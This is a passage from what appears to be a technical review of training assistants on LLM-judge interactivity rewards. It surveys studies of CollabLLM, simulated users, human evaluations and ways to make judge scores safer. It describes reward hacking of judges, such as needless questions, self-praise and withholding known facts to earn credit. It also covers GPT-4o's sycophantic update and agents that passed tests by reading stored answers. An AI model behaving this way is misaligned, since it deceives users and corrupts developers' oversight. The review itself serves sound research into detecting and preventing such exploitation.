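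About 90% of the rubric weight rewarded a reply for containing something, and less than 9% penalised errors or unwanted content. The policy learned to add more content, which the rubric rewarded. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) reports a similar split in clinical consultation. Training raised the rubric score, but judges from two model families preferred the untrained model's replies when shown them without a rubric. One preferred them in about two-thirds of pairs and the other in nearly all.

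The CollabLLM interactivity rubric is lopsided in the same way, so a perfectly accurate judge could follow it and still reward over-asking.

### From single replies to conversations

None of these experiments trained a policy on an interactivity score. Some of the medical prompts contain several conversation turns, but the policy writes only one reply, which nobody answers. How far the findings apply to a reward like CollabLLM's depends on the kind of exploit.

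A reply such as a lone "{" probably wouldn't work as an exploit in CollabLLM, because the simulated user would complain, the task would fail, and the model would lose the task-success part of its reward. Fluent exploits are more likely, such as a warm closing, an extra question, or the claim "I now have all the details I need" when the assistant is still missing some.

If 10% of a policy's replies end with a needless question and the judge wrongly credits half of those, the exposure is 12.8 undeserved rewards per step of 256 replies. In one case in the maths runs, 1.92 per step was enough for a model to learn the exploit. The comparison is loose, because the maths judges gave either full reward or none, while an interactivity judge might raise a grade by only one level. But nobody would need to plant the habit in a chat model first.

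By CHERRL's two measures, needless questions should also appear early and become common quickly, whereas self-praise may take much longer. A check at step 300 would have found no hacking in either of CHERRL's self-praise runs.

Adding a reliable term to the reward does not guarantee that a model won't exploit the judge. In CHERRL, the clean score was always part of the reward and could contribute up to twice as much as the bonus, yet the policy still learned to pursue the bonus. CollabLLM's task-success term corresponds to the clean score, and it would probably help least in document writing, where it hardly varies.

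The finding about hard problems transfers less directly, because all of these experiments used GRPO. For an interactivity judge, a hard prompt would be one where most replies get a low grade, so a single needless question can raise a reply's grade above the rest of its group. DPO, which CollabLLM's best model used, has no such group, and a pair counts the same whether the other replies were good or bad.

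Conversations also allow exploits that a single reply doesn't. An assistant could hold back something it already knows, ask about it, and earn credit for using the answer in the next turn. A simulated user that always answers would make this look like good teamwork. The most direct test would be to repeat CHERRL with a simulated user and a bonus for needless questions, and see whether the clean score falls.

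## What training for interactivity does for human users

CollabLLM's gains in interactivity were measured with a judge and a simulated user, so only studies with people can show whether users also had better conversations. Few such studies exist, and they report much smaller gains than one would expect from the judges' scores.

### CollabLLM's study with people

Wu and colleagues recruited 201 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a site for small paid tasks. Each person wrote a document with one of three anonymous assistants: Base, Proactive Base (the same model with a prompt to ask questions) or the trained CollabLLM model. The study had three steps:

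1. The participant received a document type at random (blog post, creative writing or personal statement), chose a topic, and made notes by answering at least six questions about it.
2. They worked on the document with the assistant for at least eight exchanges and rated the interaction from 1 to 10 after every three.
3. They rated the finished document and the whole interaction on the same scale. The researchers also recorded the time they took.

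| Share of participants who | Base | CollabLLM |
|---|---|---|
| Rated the document at least "good" | 88.5% | 91.4% |
| Rated the document "very good" | 39.3% | 56.9% |
| Found the assistant highly engaging | 42.6% | 63.8% |

The headline result is a 17.6% rise in user satisfaction. This matches the difference between 56.9% and 39.3%, so the rise appears to be in percentage points and to measure satisfaction with the document rather than the conversation. The percentages are consistent with 33 people out of 58 and 24 out of 61. With groups that small, chance alone would produce a gap this large about 5% of the time. The evidence for engagement is a little stronger, since chance would produce the engagement gap about 2% of the time.

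Comparing the trained model only with Base also overstates its advantage, because the other baseline sometimes scored higher. In Microsoft Research's account of the project, Wu and colleagues report that the trained model beat the best baseline by 0.12 points for the document and 0.14 for the interaction. On a scale from 1 to 10, 0.14 points is less than 2% of the range, while the judge's interactivity score for documents rose by 30% of its range. People gave all the assistants fairly high marks, which left less room for improvement, but anyone who had seen only the judge's scores would still have expected users to notice a much bigger difference.

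Participants who used CollabLLM finished 129 seconds (10.4%) faster than those who used Base and 15.6% faster than those who used Proactive Base. These figures imply sessions of about 18.5 minutes with CollabLLM, 20.7 with Base and 22 with Proactive Base. Wu and colleagues blame Proactive Base's slower sessions on its unnecessary questions. Ratings of Base fell between the sixth and ninth exchanges, while ratings of the other two assistants rose as the conversation went on.

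In the comments, one participant said that CollabLLM's questions made them think of things they had never thought of, while another complained that it "asked me to repeat information I had already given it". A user of Proactive Base similarly complained that it asked "the same questions over and over". Wu and colleagues don't report how common these complaints were, but training evidently didn't eliminate the problem, and the interactivity rubric gives the judge no reason to mark it down.

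Two features of the study probably helped an assistant that asks questions. Participants were told to share their notes gradually instead of pasting them all in at once, and to answer the assistant's questions. The simulated user in training had similar instructions, so these participants behaved more like it than ordinary users might. Participants also had to complete at least eight exchanges, even if they were happy with the first draft, and an assistant with more questions gave them something to talk about.

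The study tests the whole training method and can't isolate the effect of the interactivity score, because the reward also included task success and a token penalty. The token penalty could easily account for much of the time saved.

### The same judges with different simulated users

*Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* (Suh, Raj and colleagues, 2026) reports a more controlled experiment on whether the choice of simulated user affects how well the trained assistant works with people. Every assistant in the main comparison started as Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, a small open chat model, and was trained with GRPO on conversations of up to five exchanges.

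The researchers also kept the judges and the rubric the same. Two open models, Qwen3-32B and Mistral-Small-3.1-24B, scored each conversation from 0 to 10, and the reward was the average of their scores. The rubric was CollabLLM's helpfulness rubric on a longer scale. The experiment therefore tests training on judges' scores in general, not on an interactivity score.

Only the simulated user differed. All four versions came from the same model, Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct:

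- The basic role-player wrote every user message, following the instructions that CollabLLM gave its simulated user.
- The role-player with a real opening had the same instructions, but each conversation began with a real person's message.
- The role-player with personas also began with a real message, and often adopted a manner such as impatience or careless typing.
- The fitted simulator had no acting instructions. The researchers trained it to predict what users wrote in about 269,000 real conversations from WildChat, a collection of chats with OpenAI models.

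They then recruited 283 people on the research site Prolific to write the same three types of document as in the CollabLLM study. Each person saw replies from two assistants side by side, chose the better one and continued the conversation from there for at least five exchanges. This study covered the untrained assistant and the assistants trained with two of the simulators. In the table, the judges' scores run from 0 to 100, and a win rate of 50% would mean people had no preference.

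| Simulator used in training | Judges' score with that simulator | Judges' score with the other simulator | Win rate with people against the untrained assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic role-player | 68.5 → 88.5 | 60.9 → 72.9 | 50.6% (46.5 to 54.9) |
| Fitted simulator | 60.9 → 82.5 | 68.5 → 88.7 | 58.1% (54.3 to 61.8) |

Each assistant's score rose by at least 20 points with its own simulator, so a developer who looked only at the training reward would have considered both runs a success. But people preferred only one of the two to the untrained model. In a direct comparison, they chose the preferred assistant over the other trained one 57.3% of the time.

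The third column gives a warning sign that is easy to obtain. The assistant trained with the basic role-player gained only 12 points when it was tested with the fitted simulator, while the other assistant did well with both. Suh and colleagues conclude that role-players expose an assistant to too narrow a range of behaviour because they tend to be cooperative and predictable. Role-players also almost never end a conversation, while the fitted simulator usually ended it when the real person had. This matters for interactivity because a simulated user who never leaves can't show the assistant that it has asked too many questions.

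Participants' comments suggest what the assistants had learned. They often described the assistant trained with the basic role-player as thorough but stiff and full of bullet points. The assistant trained with the fitted simulator seemed more natural and more attentive to what they had said, though some found its replies too long.

Suh and colleagues compared all four simulators on WildBench, a benchmark of 1,024 difficult conversations from real users. Three judges not used in training checked each reply against a list of requirements.

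| Assistant | Requirements met |
|---|---|
| Untrained | 51.1% |
| Basic role-player | 53.6% |
| Role-player with a real opening | 56.6% |
| Role-player with personas | 57.7% |
| Fitted simulator | 61.5% |

A real opening message accounts for 3 of the 7.9 points between the basic role-player and the fitted simulator, so some of the difference in the study with people may come from better opening messages rather than from how the simulated user behaved afterwards. The fitted simulator's advantage over the basic role-player was largest in creative writing, at 12.9 points, and the two did about equally well on maths and coding. Building the role-player with personas from a larger, newer model didn't significantly improve the assistant, but a larger fitted simulator did.

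An assistant can also improve without a simulator. Suh and colleagues trained one on single replies to real conversation histories, and it met 61.0% of the requirements, almost the same as with the fitted simulator. This method has an advantage on WildBench, which also tests single replies to fixed histories. In simulated conversations, the assistant trained with the fitted simulator scored higher, but only by 0.9 to 2.2 points out of 100.

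### How much the judges were to blame

In Appendix A, Suh and colleagues acknowledge the risk of reward hacking in their experiment. To reduce it, they used more than one judge in training and different judges for WildBench. They don't measure how much reward hacking took place, and the 20-point gains can't show it because the training judges did the scoring.

People's choices are better evidence. Training with the basic role-player raised the judges' scores substantially but brought no measurable benefit to users. The judges can't fully explain this, because the assistant that people preferred was trained with the same judges and rubric. Perhaps the judges overrated replies more often in role-played conversations, or they graded those conversations correctly but the skills were of little use with real people. The experiment doesn't distinguish between these possibilities.

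### Whether the two studies conflict

CollabLLM's simulated user was a role-player, and Suh and colleagues took their basic role-player's instructions from it. But the studies differ in many other ways, so Suh and colleagues' negative result may not mean that CollabLLM's method doesn't work.

| | CollabLLM study | Simulator experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-3B |
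| Reward | Task success, token penalty and a judge's score | Two judges' helpfulness scores |
| Training conversations | Documents, coding and maths | General chat |
| Role-playing model | GPT-4o-mini | Qwen2.5-14B |
| What people used | One assistant for a whole conversation | Two assistants side by side |
| What the researchers measured | Ratings and time | Choice of reply at every turn |

CollabLLM's reward relied partly on evidence outside the judge, because its measure of task success compared each document with a published article. Its training also included the kind of task that people did in the study. Either difference could explain why it helped users more.

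How people compared the assistants may matter too. Choosing between them at every turn could undervalue an assistant that asks good questions, as grading single replies does. A rating of the whole conversation can account for what those questions led to. Suh and colleagues also had participants explain each choice with guidance from the rubric, which may have drawn attention to helpfulness.

The results are also closer than they look, since both studies would fit a small benefit from training with a role-player. CollabLLM's margins over its best baseline were small, and the range for the basic role-player's win rate extends up to 54.9%.

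*Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction* (Pranav M R, Cherep and colleagues, 2026) reports a more encouraging result with an assistant that asks questions about the picture a user wants, then writes a description for an image generator. In training, the researchers removed details from a full description, and the assistant questioned a simulated user to recover them. The reward was the share of missing details that appeared in the assistant's final description.

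They then ran a preregistered study with 76 people and 456 sessions. The trained assistant helped people match a reference picture better than the untrained model did, while asking fewer questions and taking less time. Their simulated user was also a model following instructions, so role-players can work in some settings. But this simulator only had to answer questions about a known picture, which is easier to do realistically than playing someone who is still deciding what to write.

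### When extra questions are worth it

Asking more questions helps when a request is ambiguous but wastes time when it is clear. Wu and colleagues tested both cases in their short-story test, using questions from *Abg-CoQA* (Guo, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) that people had labeled as ambiguous or clear. A response counted as correct if the model asked for clarification when the question was ambiguous or answered directly when it was clear. The CollabLLM model in this test had trained only on coding.

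| Model | Asked when ambiguous | Answered when clear |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B before training | 16.3% | 90.4% |
| CollabLLM | 52.8% | 72.3% |
| GPT-4o | 15.4% | 95.6% |

Wu and colleagues average the two columns, which gives CollabLLM 62.6% and the untrained model 53.3%. This average treats ambiguous and clear questions as equally common. In the full dataset, only 994 of 8,615 questions (11.5%) are ambiguous, even though Guo and colleagues searched for questions likely to be ambiguous.

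For 1,000 questions with the same mix, training would add about 42 needed clarifying questions and 160 needless ones. The share of correct responses would fall from 81.9% to 70.1%. About four in five of the model's clarifying questions would be needless both before and after training, but the trained model would ask three times as many.

If both kinds of mistake cost the same, the trade is worth making when more than 33% of requests are ambiguous. Usually they don't cost the same. Suppose a needed question saves the user r times as much effort as a needless question costs. Training then pays off when

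share of ambiguous requests > 18.1 / (18.1 + 36.6 × r)

where 36.6 is the gain in percentage points on ambiguous questions and 18.1 is the loss on clear ones.

| Benefit of a needed question, relative to the cost of a needless one | Ambiguous requests needed to break even |
|---|---|
| 1 | 33% |
| 2 | 20% |
| 5 | 9% |
| 10 | 5% |

In the earlier example, answering a question takes the user 10 seconds and correcting a wrong draft takes 60. If an ambiguous request has two equally likely meanings, guessing takes 30 seconds of the user's time on average, so asking saves 20. r is therefore 2, and the extra questions save time overall if more than a fifth of requests are ambiguous. If a wrong guess instead takes ten minutes to correct, perhaps because the assistant has already sent the letter, r is 29 and the threshold drops below 2%.

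An assistant can make the same calculation for each question instead of asking more in general. *Value of Information* (2026) describes an agent that estimates how much an answer would improve its decision and asks only if that improvement outweighs the burden of asking. In *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning*, Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues (2026) add that users can often correct a result without being asked anything. They found that asking first isn't always efficient when corrections are easy. For example, a user can just change the date in a draft letter.

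The Abg-CoQA figures may also make CollabLLM look worse than it is. Two annotators who labelled the same 68 questions agreed only weakly about which were ambiguous (kappa 0.26), so some of CollabLLM's "needless" clarifying questions may have been reasonable. The annotators also usually saw one or two earlier questions and answers, while the prompt that Wu and colleagues print contains only the story and the current question. A question such as "What did she do?" may be clear after an exchange about one character but unclear without it. The test can also make a model look better than it is, because it gives credit for any clarifying question about an ambiguous question, even one that asks about the wrong thing.

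Training made the model better at telling ambiguous questions from clear ones, not just more likely to ask for clarification. A standard measure of this ability, d′ (d-prime), accounts for a model's general tendency to ask and is 0 if the model can't tell the two kinds of question apart. The untrained model scores 0.32 and CollabLLM scores 0.66. GPT-4o scores about the same as CollabLLM, at 0.69, but asked much less often.

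Many newer models need less training to ask clarifying questions. In *HumanAgencyBench* (2025), a test of whether assistants support their users' control over decisions, 12 older models scored under 10% for asking them. Four of the newest models at the time, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, scored between 62% and 81%. Rewarding more questions can help a model that almost never asks, but if a model already asks most of the questions it should, a larger share of the extra ones would probably be needless.

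### Satisfied users may check less

Even a useful question can have a drawback that users' ratings don't capture. In *Is That Clear?*, Zheng, Zheng and colleagues (2026) gave 180 people everyday decisions to make with an assistant, such as choosing a smart lock or a flat. For half of the participants, the assistant asked two questions about their preferences before replying. Each person received one reply that met all the stated requirements and two replies that each broke one requirement.

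| | No questions | Two questions |
|---|---|---|
| Felt the assistant understood their needs (1–7) | 4.9 | 5.4 |
| Satisfaction with the assistant (1–7) | 4.9 | 5.3 |
| Time spent reading the reply | 81 seconds | 55 seconds |
| Accepted a correct reply unchanged | 61% | 76% |
| Accepted a faulty reply unchanged | 39% | 52% |

People who had answered questions were happier with the assistant but accepted more of its mistakes. Their acceptance of good and bad replies rose by about the same amount, so they seem to have become more willing to accept replies in general, not noticeably worse at telling good ones from bad.

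The effect was stronger for topics the assistant had asked about. People accepted 60% of replies with a mistake in one of those topics and 43% of replies with a mistake elsewhere. In the lock scenario, for example, the assistant could ask whether the user wanted to install the lock themselves. A faulty reply followed that preference but made a mistake on a different topic, giving a delivery time of two weeks when the user needed the lock installed within one.

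The questions may not be the only cause. When the assistant asked none, it chose the user's preferences at random, so its replies fitted less well and gave people more reason to look closely. The decisions were also imaginary, and people might check more carefully with their own money at stake. But developers who measured success by satisfaction would have seen only the improvement. CollabLLM's study couldn't have detected this problem, because it recorded what people thought of their documents, not whether they had missed mistakes.

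### When users' approval becomes the reward

If judges' scores are an unreliable guide to what users want, a developer might train on users' own ratings instead. OpenAI did this in part for an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT. It finished releasing the update on April 25, 2025 and began withdrawing it three days later. The update made the model sycophantic, or too eager to please. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions.

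The update added a reward based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI's early assessment was that this and other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. OpenAI also thought that the model's memory of past conversations could make the problem worse in some cases. The new reward came from real users rather than an interactivity judge, so the episode isn't direct evidence about such judges, but it does show that replacing a judge with people doesn't remove the danger of optimising for a proxy.

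Before the release, OpenAI's automatic evaluations of the update generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the model seemed to like it. Some expert testers said its behaviour felt slightly off, but none of the tests specifically measured sycophancy. OpenAI released the update because of the positive results from users and later called this the wrong decision.

The tests had much the same weakness as the reward, because both relied on what users liked at the time. The company said in its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and had not fully considered how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time. CollabLLM's participants also gave their ratings during or just after a single session. Those ratings are better evidence than a judge's score, but they can't show whether someone still thought the assistant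 had been useful a week later.

Training an assistant to ask questions could make it less sycophantic if the questions challenge the user. One participant in CollabLLM's study complained that Base "just agreed with me on pretty much everything". But an interactivity rubric doesn't require questions to challenge the user. If the user with the broken heating wants to threaten to stop paying rent, an assistant can get credit for a relevant question by asking how angry the letter should sound. Asking whether the user has checked that withholding rent is legal would help more, although the user might like it less.

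## Ways to make a judge's score safer to train on

Most safeguards address only one kind of error, so a developer needs several, including some that don't depend on a judge.

### Reducing noise

CollabLLM scores a reply by simulating three continuations and grading each one once. A developer could reduce noise in the score by grading each continuation several times or simulating more continuations.

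| Continuations | Gradings of each | Variance of the reply's average score |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 | 0.67 |
| 3 | 3 | 0.44 |
| 3 | Unlimited | 0.33 |
| 6 | 1 | 0.33 |

Grading the same continuations again takes less compute because it needs no new simulated messages, but under these assumptions it can't work better than doubling the number of continuations would.

A panel of different judges can also reduce noise, though shared mistakes limit the benefit. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) tested nine judges from seven model families on three language tasks, such as deciding whether one sentence implies another, with each item labelled by a hundred people. On one task, the average correlation between the judges' errors was 0.391. By the same arithmetic as for Afrin and Shihab's panel of four, the nine judges were equivalent to only about 2.2 independent ones. Five judges were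 equivalent to 2.0, and an unlimited number with the same correlation would be equivalent to only 2.6.

The result was similar on RewardBench, a set of paired replies in which one is known to be better. The panel chose correctly 92.7% of the time and its best member 95.5%. A developer needs reliable labels to find the best member, so a panel still helps protect against picking a poor judge. But these tasks had right answers, and judges may share more or fewer errors when they grade conversations.

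Choosing judges from different companies made their errors only slightly less alike. In the sentence task, errors had a correlation of about 0.44 within a company and 0.39 between companies, and each of the three most similar pairs combined judges from different companies. Asking the judges to reason first made their errors more alike.

Developers can use disagreement within a panel of judges to choose which conversations people should check. The panel was right on 91% of the items where all nine judges agreed and 63% of the rest. However, this check will not catch a policy that learns to cause unanimous mistakes.

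### Reducing bias

When a judge compares two replies, a developer can show them in both orders and discard pairs where the verdict changes. Telling the judge to ignore the order is less reliable. All nine of Kohli's judges were given such an instruction and still tended to favour the first reply on RewardBench.

Developers can control for length by penalising tokens or comparing replies of similar length, though a length correction didn't stop quality from declining in the earlier DPO experiments.

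Narrow yes-or-no criteria make it harder for a judge's general impression to raise the score. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of research on unreliable graders, describes a checklist judge that was less accurate on RewardBench than specialised reward models but produced better policies when used as the training reward.

The criteria have to be narrow enough, though. In a third of the undeserved credits that Mahmoud and colleagues classified, the item had several conditions and the reply met only some of them, even though the prompt told the judge to require them all. Splitting such items should therefore work better than adding another instruction. For the user who wants a letter about broken heating, a developer could replace the three-level interactivity scale with four questions:

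- Did the assistant ask for every missing detail that the letter needs?
- Did it ask for anything the user had already said?
- Did it ask anything whose answer would not change the letter?
- Did it write the letter once it had enough information?

A "yes" to the second or third question should lower the score, and these penalties need enough weight to affect training. In one medical training run by Mahmoud and colleagues, penalties carried less than 9% of the weight. The share of items the policy met rose from 28% to 43% for items that rewarded content, but fell from 52% to 50% for items that penalised errors or unwanted content.

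A judge still has to decide whether an answer would change the letter. *Checking the Checkers* reports that the accuracy of 18 judges on the harder half of a set of disputed checklist items ranged from 56% to 85%, where guessing would give 50%. Interactivity rubrics usually have to be written without a reference answer, and the review also reports that checklists written this way trained worse policies, with HealthBench scores of 32.0 against 35.9 for checklists written with one.

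### Calibrating a judge on human labels

A developer can also adjust a judge's prompt until its grades match people's, but a small set of labels can make the judge look much better than it is. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle*, a September 2026 report on commercial AI systems, describes a judge that rated code from 1 to 5. With a prompt tuned on 15 code directories, it gave the same score as senior engineers on 80% of them. On the full set of 54, the same prompt matched only 51.9% of the reference scores.

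These percentages correspond to 12 matches out of 15 and 28 out of 54. If the 15 directories gave the same result both times, the judge matched 16 of the other 39, or 41%. Some of that drop may come from the reference scores for those 39, which another model produced after the developers had tuned it to agree with the engineers. Fifteen labels are also too few to measure agreement well. Even without any tuning, 12 matches out of 15 would be compatible with a true rate from 52% to 96%.

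Rewriting the rubric four times lowered agreement on the full set from 46.3% to 42.6%. Moving the judge's reasons before its score, with no change to the rubric, then raised agreement to 51.9%. That is only three more matches than with the original prompt, so it's weak evidence for the reordering, which most judge prompts already use.

A developer needs around 400 labelled conversations that were not used in tuning to measure agreement to within about 5 percentage points. Correcting for the judge's bias can reduce the need for human labels but can't remove it. Kohli cites a proof by Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2025) that this correction can at most halve the number of labels needed when the judge is no more capable than the model it grades.

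Calibration also becomes outdated as training changes the policy's replies, so the developer needs new labels for the new replies.

### Detecting exploitation during training

Penalizing a policy for moving away from its starting model doesn't reliably stop it from exploiting the judge. Wang and colleagues describe such a penalty as part of CHERRL's training objective, yet hacking still appeared in most runs.

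Early stopping needs a signal other than the training score. Mahmoud and colleagues found that a policy trained with a weak medical judge did best on HealthBench at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450. In all their runs, the training judge's score peaked at or near the end.

They also propose a stopping signal that needs no judge. It compares the policy's behaviour with and without the rubric:

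1. Put the rubric in the policy's instructions and generate ten replies to each of 300 prompts.
2. Calculate how probable the policy finds those replies with the rubric and without it.
3. Take the average difference in log-probability per token.

The difference shrinks as the policy learns to follow the rubric without seeing it. In all four main runs, this signal peaked within 100 steps of when the score from a panel of three stronger judges peaked. But it measures how well the policy has learned the rubric, so it can't show that the rubric is wrong. In the medical run with the stronger judge, it kept improving to the end, although judges grading without the rubric preferred the untrained model.

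A held-out judge, which never supplies the reward, can catch the training judge's mistakes if it uses the same rubric, and faults in the rubric itself if it compares replies without it. But held-out judges may share the training judge's weaknesses. For example, refusals that a model learned in training fooled both a gold judge and GPT-4.1. People therefore also need to read some of the highest-scoring replies.

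#### Checks that don't use a judge

Programs can check some things without a judge, such as whether code passes its tests or a question repeats an earlier one word for word. The system in *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* rejects any change that fails such a check, regardless of the judge's verdict. In about 50 rounds of automatic prompt changes, the developers logged 13 rejections or reversals. Six of these followed a drop in the pass rate, which in one case fell from 88.9% to 33.3%.

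A training program should discard a reply whose score it can't read instead of giving it a default score. In one case, an automatic optimiser replaced the judge's whole rubric with a placeholder, so the judge stopped giving readable scores. The program that read the scores filled in a 3 each time, which happened to be closer to the average human score than the judge's real scores had been. The measured error fell from 0.96 to 0.92, and the system selected the broken prompt.

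The developers also plant canary cases, which a system can pass only by cheating. They got the idea from a faulty test whose expected answer made no sense. Agents that had found stored answers passed all 47 tests in that set, including the faulty one, but scored 68.1% when they couldn't read the files. A canary case for an interactivity judge would be a conversation in which the assistant asks the same question three times, since a top grade would show that something was wrong.

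*Gaia2* (2026), a benchmark for AI agents, tests its automatic grader by altering correct actions so that they should either stay correct or become wrong. An early version of the grader failed as a training reward because an agent learned to fill its messages with increasingly complex code, which led the grader to accept wrong actions. A style check stopped this in later runs, but the researchers added it only after they had discovered the exploit.

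A program can't decide whether a new question is relevant. The report on commercial systems found no mechanical fix for three of its eleven types of failure. In one of these three, a judge rated a stray punctuation mark as more serious than an illegal contract term.

#### Finding hacking in the training logs

Wang and colleagues built an AI agent that searches CHERRL's training logs for signs of reward hacking. The agent can read the prompts, replies, rubrics and overall scores, but not the clean score or the planted bonus. It compares early and late replies, guesses which habit the policy is exploiting, counts how often the habit occurs, and narrows down when it began to spread. The table shows results for the version that uses Qwen3.5-plus.

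| Run | Reference onset (range) | Agent's estimate | Error in steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| VerInstruct, self-praise | 478 (478–492) | 482 | 4 |
| VerInstruct, words | 116 (115–161) | 132 | 16 |
| VerInstruct, format | 301 (301–443) | 383 | 82 |
| HealthBench, words | 91 (91–95) | 86 | 5 |
| HealthBench, tone | 68 (68–79) | 75 | 7 |
| HealthBench, self-praise | 460 (460–466) | 454 | 6 |

The agent found hacking in all six runs, and its estimates of when the hacking began were off by an average of 20 steps. The largest error was for the format bias, which spread so gradually that its onset is uncertain, but the estimate was still within the reference range. General coding agents also found hacking in all six runs, but their average errors were 33 to 70 steps. Simpler monitors that judged each step separately missed the hacking in three runs.

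All six runs contained hacking, so these results can't show how often the agent would raise a false alarm. Each run also had only one planted bias, with a large bonus. And the agent could compare early replies with late ones, which is harder when hacking has just begun.

### Rewarding questions for what they achieve

Developers can also reward questions that lead to a correct answer or bring out missing information, instead of asking a judge whether a conversation seems interactive.

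#### Paying only when the answer is correct

Chen, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning While Asking*, trained a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model to ask questions while it works. A wrong answer earns nothing. A correct answer earns a base reward, and any questions can add a bonus:

reward = base × (1 + efficiency × helpfulness)

A judge rates the questions' helpfulness from 0 to 1. Efficiency is 1 for a single question and falls to 0 at the maximum number. With a base reward of 1 and a maximum of five questions, a correct answer after one question rated 0.9 earns 1.9. After three questions with the same rating, it earns 1.45.

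A correct answer without any questions earns 1. If the answer is still correct, a needless question raises the reward whenever the judge gives it any credit. A helpfulness rating of 0.2, for example, raises the reward to 1.2. Requiring a correct answer prevents the policy from earning a bonus for questions followed by a wrong answer, but it doesn't prevent over-asking on easy tasks. Subtracting a fixed penalty for each question would help.

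Chen and colleagues trained one version that could ask a simulated user questions and another that had to answer its own questions. The benefit of asking the user depended on the task.

| Task | Answered its own questions | Could ask the user |
|---|---|---|
| Maths: accuracy | 20.8 | 32.7 |
| Coding: tests passed | 10.9 | 22.9 |
| Documents: BLEU | 41.1 | 41.4 |

In maths and coding, the user's answers evidently helped. In document writing, where CollabLLM's interactivity score improved most, they made almost no difference.

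The judge's part of the reward also seems to matter. Without the bonus for questions, maths accuracy fell to 27.5% and conversations lengthened from 1.80 to 2.04 turns. When the bonus depended only on helpfulness, not efficiency, conversations lengthened to 2.63 turns.

On the short-story questions from Abg-CoQA, the model asked for clarification on 49.5% of ambiguous questions and answered 70.5% of clear ones directly, both slightly below CollabLLM's figures. The two models had different starting models, but the result gives no sign that requiring a correct answer reduced over-asking. In a separate study, eight people from the research group preferred the trained model to its starting model 52% to 20%. Every maths problem in that study had missing information, so the study couldn't test whether needless questions would annoy people.

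#### Rewarding questions that reveal missing information

Huang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching Language Models To Gather Information Proactively*, used writing tasks from professionals in 25 fields. They showed the assistant the goal and the background facts but hid the recommended procedure and the required format. The assistant could ask a simulated user up to five questions. A question earned 1 if the simulated user would need any of the hidden sentences to answer it, and 0 otherwise.

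GPT-4o then wrote the document from the conversation, and a judge checked it against a list of requirements. Documents based on the trained model's questions met 65% of the requirements, compared with 50% before training. Training the model to imitate invented conversations lowered the score to 46%. Three annotators also compared the trained model's outputs with those of OpenAI's o3-mini in 30 pairs. They preferred the trained model's questions 62% to 20% and its outlines 50% to 22%.

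The reward has two flaws that affect interactivity. As written, it gives credit again if the assistant asks about a hidden sentence that the user has already revealed, so it can encourage repetition. It also gives credit for broad questions, because they are likely to touch on something hidden. In one example, a teacher wants help with a maths plan, and the trained model asks "How can I create a flexible lesson-plan framework", adding that the framework should adapt to the class. A real teacher might reply that they wanted the assistant to work this out.

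The annotators might not have marked this down, because Huang and colleagues told them to prefer questions that inspire further thought. Rewarding each hidden sentence only once would fix the repetition, but a language model would still decide which sentences a question had uncovered.

#### Grading against hidden requirements

AskBench, which Zhao, Fang and Cheng (2026) introduced in *When and What to Ask*, removes details from ordinary exam questions and keeps a list of what is missing. A judge marks which of the missing details each question targets. The training reward is:

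| What the assistant does | Reward |
|---|---|
| Asks about all the missing details | 1.0 |
| Asks about some of them | 0.8 |
| Asks about none of them | −0.8 |
| Answers before the last turn | −2.0 |
| Gives a correct answer on the last turn | 1.0 |
| Gives a wrong answer on the last turn | −1.0 |
| Is still asking on the last turn | −2.0 |

Unlike CollabLLM's rubric, this reward penalises pointless questions. Training a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model with it raised accuracy on questions with missing details from 33% to 62%. The model obtained every missing detail before giving 68% of its answers, up from 21%. The share of conversations in which it asked another question after obtaining every detail also rose, from 0.3% to 3%.

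However, the model also became less likely to answer clear requests. On a separate set of tasks, the original model answered all the clear ones directly, while the trained model did so only 62.5% of the time. These percentages are consistent with a sample of just eight clear tasks, so the size of the drop is uncertain. The reward could easily cause such a drop, because the formula as printed penalises any answer before the last turn, even when the assistant already has all the details.

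The same judge model supplied the training reward, the simulated user's replies and the final grades. Zhao and colleagues report that its decisions about correct answers held up when they tried other judges, but they didn't check its decisions about individual questions as thoroughly.

#### Deriving credit from the outcome

Wang and colleagues' ITPO method trains a second model to predict a conversation's result, so it doesn't need a judge to identify the useful turns. The second model gives each turn a weight, and the normalised version of ITPO divides the final reward in proportion to these weights. If a conversation earns 0.8 and its three turns have weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, the turns receive 0.40, 0.24 and 0.16.

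The researchers compared this with giving every turn the whole reward and with asking a judge to set the weights. RLOO, like GRPO, is a training algorithm that compares replies within a group.

| Task and algorithm | Whole reward for every turn | Judge sets the weights | Normalised ITPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maths accuracy, RLOO | 29.1 | 28.9 | 32.5 |
| Maths accuracy, GRPO | 26.4 | 30.6 | 31.1 |
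| Document BLEU, RLOO | 37.4 | 42.3 | 44.8 |
| Document BLEU, GRPO | 39.3 | 42.5 | 42.8 |
| Medical diagnosis, RLOO | 65.1 | 66.8 | 69.2 |
| Medical diagnosis, GRPO | 66.4 | 63.1 | 71.7 |

Normalised ITPO did best every time, though it beat the judge by half a point or less in two cases. The simpler version of ITPO did worse than the judge once, on maths with GRPO.

The judge was Qwen2.5-14B, which also played the user, and a stronger judge might have won. When people marked the best and worst turns in 32 conversations, Google's Gemini 3 Pro agreed with 58 of their 64 choices, compared with 48 for normalised ITPO and 16 expected by chance.

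The quality of the final reward also limits ITPO. BLEU needs no judge, but a judge checked the maths answers and scored the medical advice. If a developer used an interactivity score as the final reward, ITPO would learn which turns raised that score, including any turns with needless questions that the judge favoured.

### A worked audit

Suppose a team plans to train a letter-writing assistant on CollabLLM's reward for 500 steps, with 256 replies per step. The thresholds here are suggestions based on sample sizes, and nobody has tested them together.

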